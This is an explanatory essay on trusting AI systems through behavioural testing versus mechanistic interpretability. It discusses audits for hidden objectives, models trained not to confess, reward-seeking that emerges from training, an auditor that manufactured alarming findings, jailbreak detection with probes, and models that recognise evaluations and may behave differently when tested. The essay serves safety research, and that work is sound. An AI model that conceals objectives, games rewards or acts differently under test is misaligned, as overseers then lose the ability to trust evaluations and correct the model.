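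Predicting orbits is enough to tell an astronomer where Mars will be next year, but The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that it would not be enough to send a rocket to the moon. A rocket firing its engines follows a path that no planet has taken, yet Newton's law still applies to it. The essay concedes that the public will probably be satisfied if predictions alone lead to treatments for brain diseases.

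### Illusions of understanding

Scientists who use an accurate model may also come to believe that they understand more than they do, as the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They start from a well-known psychological finding that people think they know how a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it, and then lower their estimate of their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to overestimate their understanding in a similar way when they rely on an AI system whose predictions keep coming true.

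They describe two other illusions. Scientists may believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only the ones their AI tools can test. For instance, a psychologist who replaces volunteers with a language model can study what people write about pain, but not how they react to it. Scientists may also regard an AI system as objective when it reflects the views of those who built it and those who produced its data. If a whole field uses the same tools, it could publish more while understanding less, and nobody taking a different approach would be left to notice the problem.

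Messeri and Crockett warned of these illusions but did not measure how often they occur. A later experiment provides some evidence for the first one. Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*, asked 73 researchers and doctoral students and 25 language models to predict which features of academic papers go together with discussion of racial or gender inequality, and to propose a theory of why. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models' average score for single features was 0.62 on gender, against 0.58 for the humans, and the two groups tied on race. Judges who did not know the source rated the models' theories more highly, partly because they contained more causes and more hidden variables, but this extra complexity was not associated with better predictions.

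People's own theories can create the same illusion. The theory linking serotonin genes to depression seemed plausible for years but was mostly wrong. Li and colleagues also found that the language models revised a theory more readily than the human scientists did when the results contradicted it. In either case, feeling that one understands something is weak evidence that one does, and testing predictions is one of the better ways to check.

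### Proofs that a computer can check

In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) points out that even grandmasters cannot always explain why a chess engine prefers one move to another, but that they trust the engine because it wins. Jeannot worries that science will end up in the same position, relying on theories that predict well but that nobody can follow or correct.

This could have happened first in mathematics. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Anthropic's Claude had solved in a few hours a problem he had worked on for several weeks. In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Jeannot notes that the solution used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated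 proof that multiplying two large matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, where n is the number of rows in each. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

Readers can accept that last result without trusting OpenAI's record, because the exponent has a formal proof in Lean, a *proof checker*. In a formal proof, each line must follow from earlier lines or from the axioms by one of a fixed list of rules. Lean checks each line and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules, regardless of who wrote it or whether anyone could explain the idea behind it. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 1,003 may take a while, but anyone can confirm that 17 × 59 does.

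A proof is a different kind of evidence from a held-out test. A model that has passed a million test cases may fail on the next one, particularly if conditions have changed, but a proof about all matrices covers even those nobody has written down. So people can rely on a theorem without understanding it, which they can't safely do with a correlation.

People who rely on a proof checker still have to understand the statement of the theorem. Suppose someone writes a formal definition of prime numbers that accidentally includes 1. The checker will accept correct proofs about the numbers defined this way, and a reader who doesn't inspect the definition will believe something false about primes. Knowing what question a proof answers is theory in a modest sense, and the checker cannot supply that knowledge.

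Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty that the result is true. A proof that people understand can show why the result holds and how to attack the next problem. For this reason, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. The programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and all submissions are made public with their authors' names. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years.

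A few other fields have exact checkers. An engineer can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order. A school can confirm that a timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once, whatever method produced it. Weather forecasters can check each day's forecast very well, but only after the event, and the check covers only that day's weather. An experiment can confirm one predicted protein structure, often after months of work, but it doesn't show whether the next prediction is right. An exact checker also needs an exact statement of what counts as correct, which nobody has for the safety of an AI system.

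## Two views on trusting AI systems: testing behaviour and understanding mechanism

No proof checker can settle whether an AI system is safe to release, so developers mostly rely on *behavioural evaluation*, which means judging a system by what it does on tests, without examining how it does it. Some researchers doubt that tests can ever justify trusting a system that might deceive its testers. They put more hope in *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

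### From tests to a release

Developers report their tests in a *system card*, a long document published with a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how the reasoning works and where it gets difficult.

Anthropic had decided in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 research tasks and checked whether its scores stayed below a fixed mark. One task was to speed up a piece of code, and a 300-fold improvement represented about 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold improvement. It also scored too high on most of the other automated tests for them to rule out the ability, so Anthropic surveyed 16 employees, asking whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had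 better tools. None of them thought so, and the company released the model with the same level of safeguards as its predecessor.

Anthropic also tested Opus 4.6's behaviour by having another AI model hold many conversations with it, looking for deception, flattery and willingness to help with misuse. It found about as little of these as in the previous version. This is weaker evidence of safety than a model's failure to do dangerous research. If testers try hard to get a model to do such research and it fails, it probably lacks the ability, but a model they can't catch lying may be either honest or good at lying.

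Rosu and Wang (2026) note in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that developers increasingly use AI auditors for such searches. They tried to train a better one. When they rewarded the auditor for alarming findings, it learned to manufacture them. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and by including models with nothing to find, which kept false alarms rare. A small model trained this way scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. It ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the answers, and had largely stopped pressing its targets for confessions.

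A strength of behavioural testing is that it allows experiments no doctor could run on a patient. A tester can put identical copies of a model in the same situation a thousand times, change one word, and see what difference it makes. The tester can therefore reach the second rung of Pearl's ladder, intervention, without any theory of the network.

### Drugs and driverless cars

People already trust many things because of their track record. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. American regulators ask drug companies for controlled trials showing that a drug works, but don't insist on an explanation of why.

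Medicine also has a case in which patients died because doctors trusted a mechanism. Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

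The drugs did what their designers intended, so studying the intended mechanism more closely would have been reassuring. Only a trial that counted deaths revealed the harm. But CAST is an imperfect precedent for AI testing, because most tests of AI models don't count harm in the world. A score on a set of invented scenarios is more like the number of extra heartbeats, an intermediate measure that people hope will track the outcome they care about. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do.

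Driverless cars are a closer parallel because they also run on neural networks that nobody fully understands. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a study of 56.7 million miles driven by the company's cars with nobody at the wheel. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that seemed to involve a serious injury. By September 2025 the company had counted 127 million miles, with 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

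These are the company's own analyses, and deaths are too rare to compare firmly over the distance driven. But the difference is large enough that it would be hard to explain away, and it did not come from anyone understanding the networks. A good average can still hide a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and dangerous but seldom causes a crash.

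Waymo's evidence also comes from real roads. The company started with human safety drivers and expanded city by city, so each stage supplied evidence for the next. The parallel therefore supports releasing AI systems gradually and recording what goes wrong more than it supports trusting tests done before release.

### Is a network too complex to take apart?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give a different reason for not waiting until someone understands the mechanism. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that large neural networks are complex systems, in which many weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part explains. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision through the activity of individual neurons.

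They also argue that a leading model is too large for a short explanation to capture fully. The numbers that define the model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could replace the terabytes, the model would not have needed to be so large. A short explanation will therefore leave out many unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

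The field's record also supports them. *Saliency maps*, for instance, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2020, researchers found that some of these maps hardly changed when they replaced parts of the network with random numbers, so the maps could not have been showing what the network had learned. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involved in one narrow task, but their account became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

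The size of AI models is a weaker objection to understanding their mechanisms than it seems. To check a model for deception, researchers might need to understand only the relevant part, just as an inspector can trace one lead pipe in a city water system too complex to describe in a paragraph. They would still have to know which part is relevant.

Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers to study patterns of activity across many neurons rather than rely on tests alone. This approach, called *representation engineering*, can strengthen or weaken a trait such as honesty without a map of how individual neurons connect. In their own example, Charney and von Neumann made weather forecasting possible by choosing a simpler description of the atmosphere. That description was still a theory, so the AI Frontiers article is more an argument about the level at which to look for theory than an argument for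 doing without it.

### What researchers have found inside

The best-known case for understanding mechanism is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei starts from the fact that nobody designs the internal workings of a modern AI system. Developers set up the training, and the workings emerge from it, much as a gardener provides a trellis without deciding where each leaf goes. Because nobody can say exactly why such a system produces one word rather than another, nobody can set firm limits on what it might do.

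Behavioural tests are even less reliable when a system may be deceptive. Amodei says that asking an AI system about its intentions is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may tell you something, but you would not rely on it. He wants a kind of brain scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power, however the system behaves.

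Researchers have made some progress towards this. The obvious approach was to find out what makes each neuron active, and some early results were encouraging, such as the discovery of a neuron that responded to cars. But most neurons in language models seemed to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

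A *sparse autoencoder* tries to undo this mixing. Suppose **x** is the list of numbers describing a network's activity at one point. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns **d**₁, **d**₂ and so on, and approximates the activity as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **b** is a constant and fᵢ is the strength of pattern i. Training forces nearly all the strengths to be zero for any given input, in the hope that the few remaining patterns, called *features*, will each have a clear meaning. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hedging or hesitation. When its researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. That is an intervention, so it is better evidence of what the feature does than a correlation would be.

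Researchers have also traced *circuits*, or chains of features. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". This is a full mechanism because researchers can use it to predict what will happen if they swap the "Texas" feature for another state's.

Amodei acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, and that researchers had worked out only a few circuits by hand. He also conceded that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly realistic conditions, and that it was too early to require brain scans of models by law because nobody knew what such laws should specify. But he said he would bet heavily on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

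The field has grown since then. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), the number of explainability papers at one workshop on trustworthy language technology rose from 2 in 2025 to 11 in 2026, mainly because of mechanistic methods. But researchers still dispute the field's basic assumptions. In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition is uncommon and that neurons usually look messy because the tools for studying them are poor. According to David Africa's summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (2026), Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% of its neurons had one main function, while only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. If that is right, whole networks may be much easier to understand than assumed, though Africa calls the most optimistic version highly speculative.

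### The search for a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether such methods could find a deliberately hidden problem. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model the secret aim of pleasing the *reward model*, the program that grades answers during training. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Then they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these quirks. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

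Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only chat with the model and did not find it.

The experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing a model's internals from the benefit of seeing its training data, because the fourth team had access to neither. People still often cite the result as a success for interpretability. Some of the successful teams did use sparse autoencoders to find features connected with reward models, but in follow-up work, ordinary search through the training documents was strongly competitive with the autoencoders. Reading those documents amounts to studying the data-generating process, and it requires no knowledge of the network's internal mechanism.

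*AuditBench* (2026) makes the comparison more cleanly, in a larger experiment. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues produced 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version by chatting with it, and in most runs also had one extra tool. It then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right.

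| Extra tool | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion | The model continues a piece of plain text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The model continues a reply whose first words someone else has chosen | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a pattern of activity associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

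Only the last of these tools works on the model's internals, and it made the investigator perform worse. The three successful tools relied on a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and without that helper they did no better than chat.

Five tools that look inside a model raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the model had learned the hidden behaviour from documents and had received the weaker kind of training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference with models that had learned the behaviour from sample conversations, and sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes didn't use its tools, couldn't tell signal from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools.

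This result is poor for interpretability, and it isn't reassuring for behavioural testing either. Text completion found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents. But all three prompting tools lost most of their advantage on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Those models are probably the closest to a system that is good at hiding something.

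### Simple probes and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already become less enthusiastic about sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to use them to detect when users ask for something harmful. They chose this practical task because they could measure success without relying on anyone's opinion of whether a feature looked meaningful.

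The rival method was a *linear probe*, one of the simplest tools available. It takes the network's activity **x**, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + c$$

If the score is above zero, the probe classifies the request as harmful. The weights **w** and the constant c come from examples that people have labelled.

Smith and colleagues trained both methods on about 4,000 requests. Some contained *jailbreaks*, tricks for getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Others only looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful sentence. They tested the methods on different datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected the autoencoder to handle this distribution shift well, because a method that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental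 patterns than one that uses thousands of raw numbers.

The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single feature from the autoencoder could not fit the training data. About 20 features fitted it and passed an ordinary held-out test, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's approximation than on the original activity, so the approximation had apparently lost some of the relevant information.

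The autoencoder did help by revealing that harmful and harmless requests in the training data differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have scored well by detecting these differences instead of harmfulness, a problem much like the leakage in medical studies. Smith and colleagues removed the differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. They thought that, given more time, they could have found the differences without the autoencoder. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes separate work in which autoencoder-based probes also did not consistently beat simpler methods.

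Smith and colleagues cut back their basic research on autoencoders but kept using them to investigate puzzling failures. The success of the linear probe has wider implications, because a probe finds a correlation between a network's internal activity and a label without explaining how the network works. This is the kind of model Breiman favoured. Access to a network's internals is therefore different from understanding its mechanism, and the practical successes so far have often needed only access.

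In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gave up his earlier belief that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He came to think that it can't meet that standard any more than behavioural tests can. A deceptive system can say whatever its testers want to hear, but the tools for looking inside it are also inaccurate, and failing to find deception does not show that it is absent. Nanda doubts that either approach will be highly reliable against systems far more intelligent than people, unless there is a breakthrough.

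A commenter on the essay made a good point in favour of studying mechanism. Researchers put little effort into making their experimental models sound harmless, whereas companies extensively polish their products' answers. Testers might therefore learn less from what a commercial model says than experiments suggest, so examining its internals would be relatively more informative.

By late 2025 Nanda's team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for methods that researchers can check against concrete tasks on today's models. He pointed to work at Anthropic in which simple steering of a Claude model's awareness of being tested worked better than complex methods. In an interview for 80,000 Hours he called probes "a really simple, really boring technique that actually work". Amodei and Nanda still agree that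 looking inside models is worthwhile, but they disagree about whether it can ever provide the confidence that tests cannot.

### Safety cases

Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect methods. Even a weak method can be worth adding if it fails for different reasons than the others. Suppose behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in five, and an internal probe misses one in two. If the two methods fail independently, one deceptive model in ten escapes both (1/5 × 1/2). If the probe catches only models that the tests would have caught anyway, one in five still escapes.

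A *safety case* organises such evidence into an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil platforms have needed one since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster. Whoever writes a safety case lists the claims that have to be true and then looks for evidence to support each one, whether it comes from testing behaviour or from understanding mechanism.

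Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four such claims about the danger that a model might try to undermine its developers' control. Apollo, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, thinks developers must be able to make all four with confidence:

1. Training gave the model no incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
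3. The model never attempted it while the developer was using it internally.
4. People would have noticed any reasoning aimed at subversion.

The first claim is about how the model came to be the way it is, the second and third are about how it behaves, and the fourth is about whether people can follow its reasoning. For now, people mostly follow it by reading the *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers.

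The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Imagine that there is a 10% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and that monitoring has found nothing. If the monitoring catches half of all attempts, the chance falls only to about 5%:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 0.05$$

If it catches 99%, the chance falls to about 0.1%. A clean record is good evidence only if the monitors would have caught bad behaviour. Showing that they would have requires some knowledge of how the model reasons, or tests in which somebody plants bad behaviour for the monitors to find.

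Outsiders can rarely check the claims about training and internal use. In November 2026, Apollo announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to examine these same four areas. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly describe the limits on their work. This access is useful to both camps because it covers test results, training and the model's written reasoning.

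### Explaining behaviour by training

Apollo's first claim calls for a theory, but not necessarily one of the network's parts. A biologist who doesn't know how a moth makes its pigment can still explain why it is dark: birds eat the moths they can see, and dark moths are harder to see on sooty trees. Several researchers now want a similar account of AI training. Like scaling laws, it would describe what training does to a model as a whole, but it would predict the model's traits instead of its loss.

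Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded answers more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, where each answer's frequency changes in proportion to its reward, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)}{\bar{r}}$$

Here s is 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, r is the reward, and a bar means the average over all answers. The trait becomes more common if it correlates positively with reward and less common if it correlates negatively.

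Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these earn 0.7 points on average while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.54 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032. One round of selection therefore raises the share of flattering answers by 0.032/0.54, or about 6 percentage points, to 26%. After ten rounds with the same rewards, the share would be 88%.

If better-written answers happen to be more flattering, a reward for good writing will also spread flattery, even if nobody rewards flattery itself. *Trait Hitchhiking* includes a simulation of this kind, in which the reward depended on an answer's quality and the trait was only correlated with that quality. Traits with a positive correlation spread, and those with a negative one declined. Training acts on the correlation between a trait and the reward, so that correlation helps cause the model's later behaviour. Real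 networks are more complicated, because a change that makes one answer more likely also affects other answers.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026). It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it against several training methods and models. They want numbers to replace the qualitative arguments that people have mostly used to predict whether training will produce dangerous traits.

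In *reward-seeking*, a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whether or not its developers intended it. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose training lasts 40 rounds, split evenly among the kinds of task, and each round doubles the odds of any strategy that earned reward in it. Reward-seeking works on every task but starts out a billion times rarer than a trick that works on only one kind. With two kinds of task, the trick's odds double 20 times and the odds of reward-seeking double 40 times. The 20 extra doublings multiply the odds of reward-seeking relative to the trick by about a million, which still leaves it about a thousand times rarer. With ten kinds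 of task, the trick's odds double only four times. The 36 extra doublings multiply the relative odds of reward-seeking by about 69 billion, so it ends up about 69 times more common than the trick.

Such a theory addresses a limitation of testing existing models: tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). For this reason Apollo, which used to concentrate on testing, ranked it second to studying how training shapes models. It still values tests as a source of hypotheses.

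Mathematics can also show what a system must contain, given how it behaves. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) builds on a 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues. The theorem applies to an agent that can see the whole state of its environment and always acts the same way in the same situation. If the agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich set of multi-step tasks, it must contain a model of how its actions change the environment. The set must be rich because an agent can do well on a simple task by always taking the same action, without predicting anything. The orbit-predicting transformer that showed no sign of having learned Newton's law had likewise been trained on only one task. The theorem supports broad testing, but knowing that a system can predict the consequences of its actions does not show which consequences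 it will aim for.

The theories of training are new, and the evidence for them is still thin. Earlier in 2026, Apollo and OpenAI took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and trained each on invented documents about what its grader and some other authority, such as its users, liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. On December 4, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the same experiment showed no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the original result may be peculiar to OpenAI's model. If Olmo's training was too uniform, the same amount of training on a wider range of tasks should make the effect appear.

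## Whether AI test results carry over to use

People who rely on behavioural evaluation and people who want to understand the mechanism disagree over whether a developer who tests a model thousands of times and sees no serious failure can infer that it will behave well in public use. That inference applies the third premise of the case for scale to safety. It can fail for reasons that flu forecasters, pollsters and hospitals have already encountered, although an AI model is in some ways easier to test than an epidemic or an electorate.

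### How much a clean record can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and testers run it n times, independently, without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

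If a model passes a number of tests without failing, statisticians can estimate the upper bound on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, by dividing three by the number of tests. This is called the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't show it. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million tests without a failure.

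Software engineers ran into this limit long ago. Under guidelines for airliners, a system whose failure would be catastrophic should fail less than once in a billion flight hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that someone who knows only that a program has run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, an AI model that has passed 10,000 tests without a failure has an even chance of getting through another 10,000 uses without one, and about one chance in 10,000 of getting through 100 million.

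An observer can claim more reliability than the test alone supports only by using other knowledge, such as a proof about part of the program. So at very low failure rates most of the confidence has to come from theory, as critics of the end-of-theory claim would expect. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the other evidence then available could support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

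Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA ruled out one way around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers had hoped that if separate teams each wrote a version of a program, the chance of every version failing at once would be the product of their small individual chances of failure. Butler and Finelli objected that this calculation assumes the versions fail independently, and that confirming the assumption would take as much testing as confirming the reliability directly. Nanda's portfolio of imperfect methods depends on the same assumption. The assumption is easier to check for these methods, because nobody expects a probe to miss only one deceptive model in a billion, and researchers can build a few dozen deceptive models to see which ones escape both the probe and another method.

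Rare AI failures are like the strong cyclones in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which were too uncommon to affect a weather model's global accuracy score. But meteorologists know that strong cyclones exist and can check the model's forecasts of them separately, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI model might fail.

AI testers have one advantage over the engineers of 1993. Flight hours take time to accumulate, while a developer can run millions of short conversations in a day, although grading them is difficult. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000, a run of 300 million tests will produce 30,000 false alarms for people to check.

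### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that the model passed every test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) showed that testers can learn more from the same queries. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply once in 5,000 attempts, and a tester can measure that chance by asking many times or by using the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, call this chance the query's *elicitation probability*.

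Most of the danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, so they studied how the highest ones grow as the number of queries increases. They found that

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. This is a power law like the one for training loss. The left side is even calculated in the same way as loss, as the negative logarithm of a probability.

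Here is an invented example. A tester measures the first two rows and calculates the rest.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 1 million | 1 in 18 |

Each tenfold increase in queries shortens the odds, although the model would probably have refused every request in the original test.

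Jones and colleagues tried forecasting risk from small tests, using AI-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 86% of the time. Over a wider range of conditions, some with only 100 test queries, their forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve.

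The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000.

They also tested for power-seeking and attempts to avoid being switched off, giving the model multiple-choice questions under 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions with which a business sets up a model for a particular job. Their forecasts of how likely the worst prompt was to produce the bad choice were off by an average of 0.05. The error was 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the ones developers most need to forecast. Models may also behave differently in open-ended work than in a multiple-choice test.

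This result favours the testers. The method uses a general theorem about extreme values and doesn't require explaining why a model complies with one request and not another. But the paper checks the method only up to a thousandfold increase in queries, and going from 10,000 tests to 100 million daily uses is a ten-thousandfold increase. The paper also assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries.

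### Tests that don't resemble use

The rule of three depends on the same assumption. Suppose 1% of the 100 million daily uses are long tasks in which the model works on someone's computer for hours, and all 10,000 tests were short conversations. Passing every test then puts no limit on failures in the long tasks. All one million long tasks could fail every day, and the calculated bound would still be 30,000 failures a day. Testing ten times as many short conversations without a failure would lower that bound to 3,000 but leave the failure rate for long tasks just as uncertain.

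The giant vaccine surveys went wrong in the same way. The pollsters could not interview people who never answered, but an AI developer can draw test queries at random from its records of what customers asked last month. Jones and colleagues suggest doing this, or running a small trial release.

Past use is still an imperfect guide. Jones and colleagues point out that people put a more capable model to new uses, and that attackers adjust their queries to how the model behaves. Google Flu Trends relied on a search engine that kept changing, but as far as anyone knows, no one ever tried to make Flu Trends fail.

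### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that closely resembles real use can mislead if the model can tell the two apart. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

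Anthropic's own assessment used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the company's automated audit, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice it made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. These figures appear in a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

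More than one tester has found this problem, and in more than one model. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability. They report in METR's *Notes* (2026) that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart. Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and, as Ivanov pointed out in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, gave the model's awareness of testing as one reason Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

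Suppose a model passes all 10,000 trials but suspects a test in 96% of them, never suspects one in real use, and behaves well whenever it is suspicious. Only the other 400 trials are then informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 0.03% to about 0.75%, or 750,000 failures a day. The bound would stay at 0.03% if the model were just as suspicious of its ordinary users, or if it behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. Anthropic asks for the latter in the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

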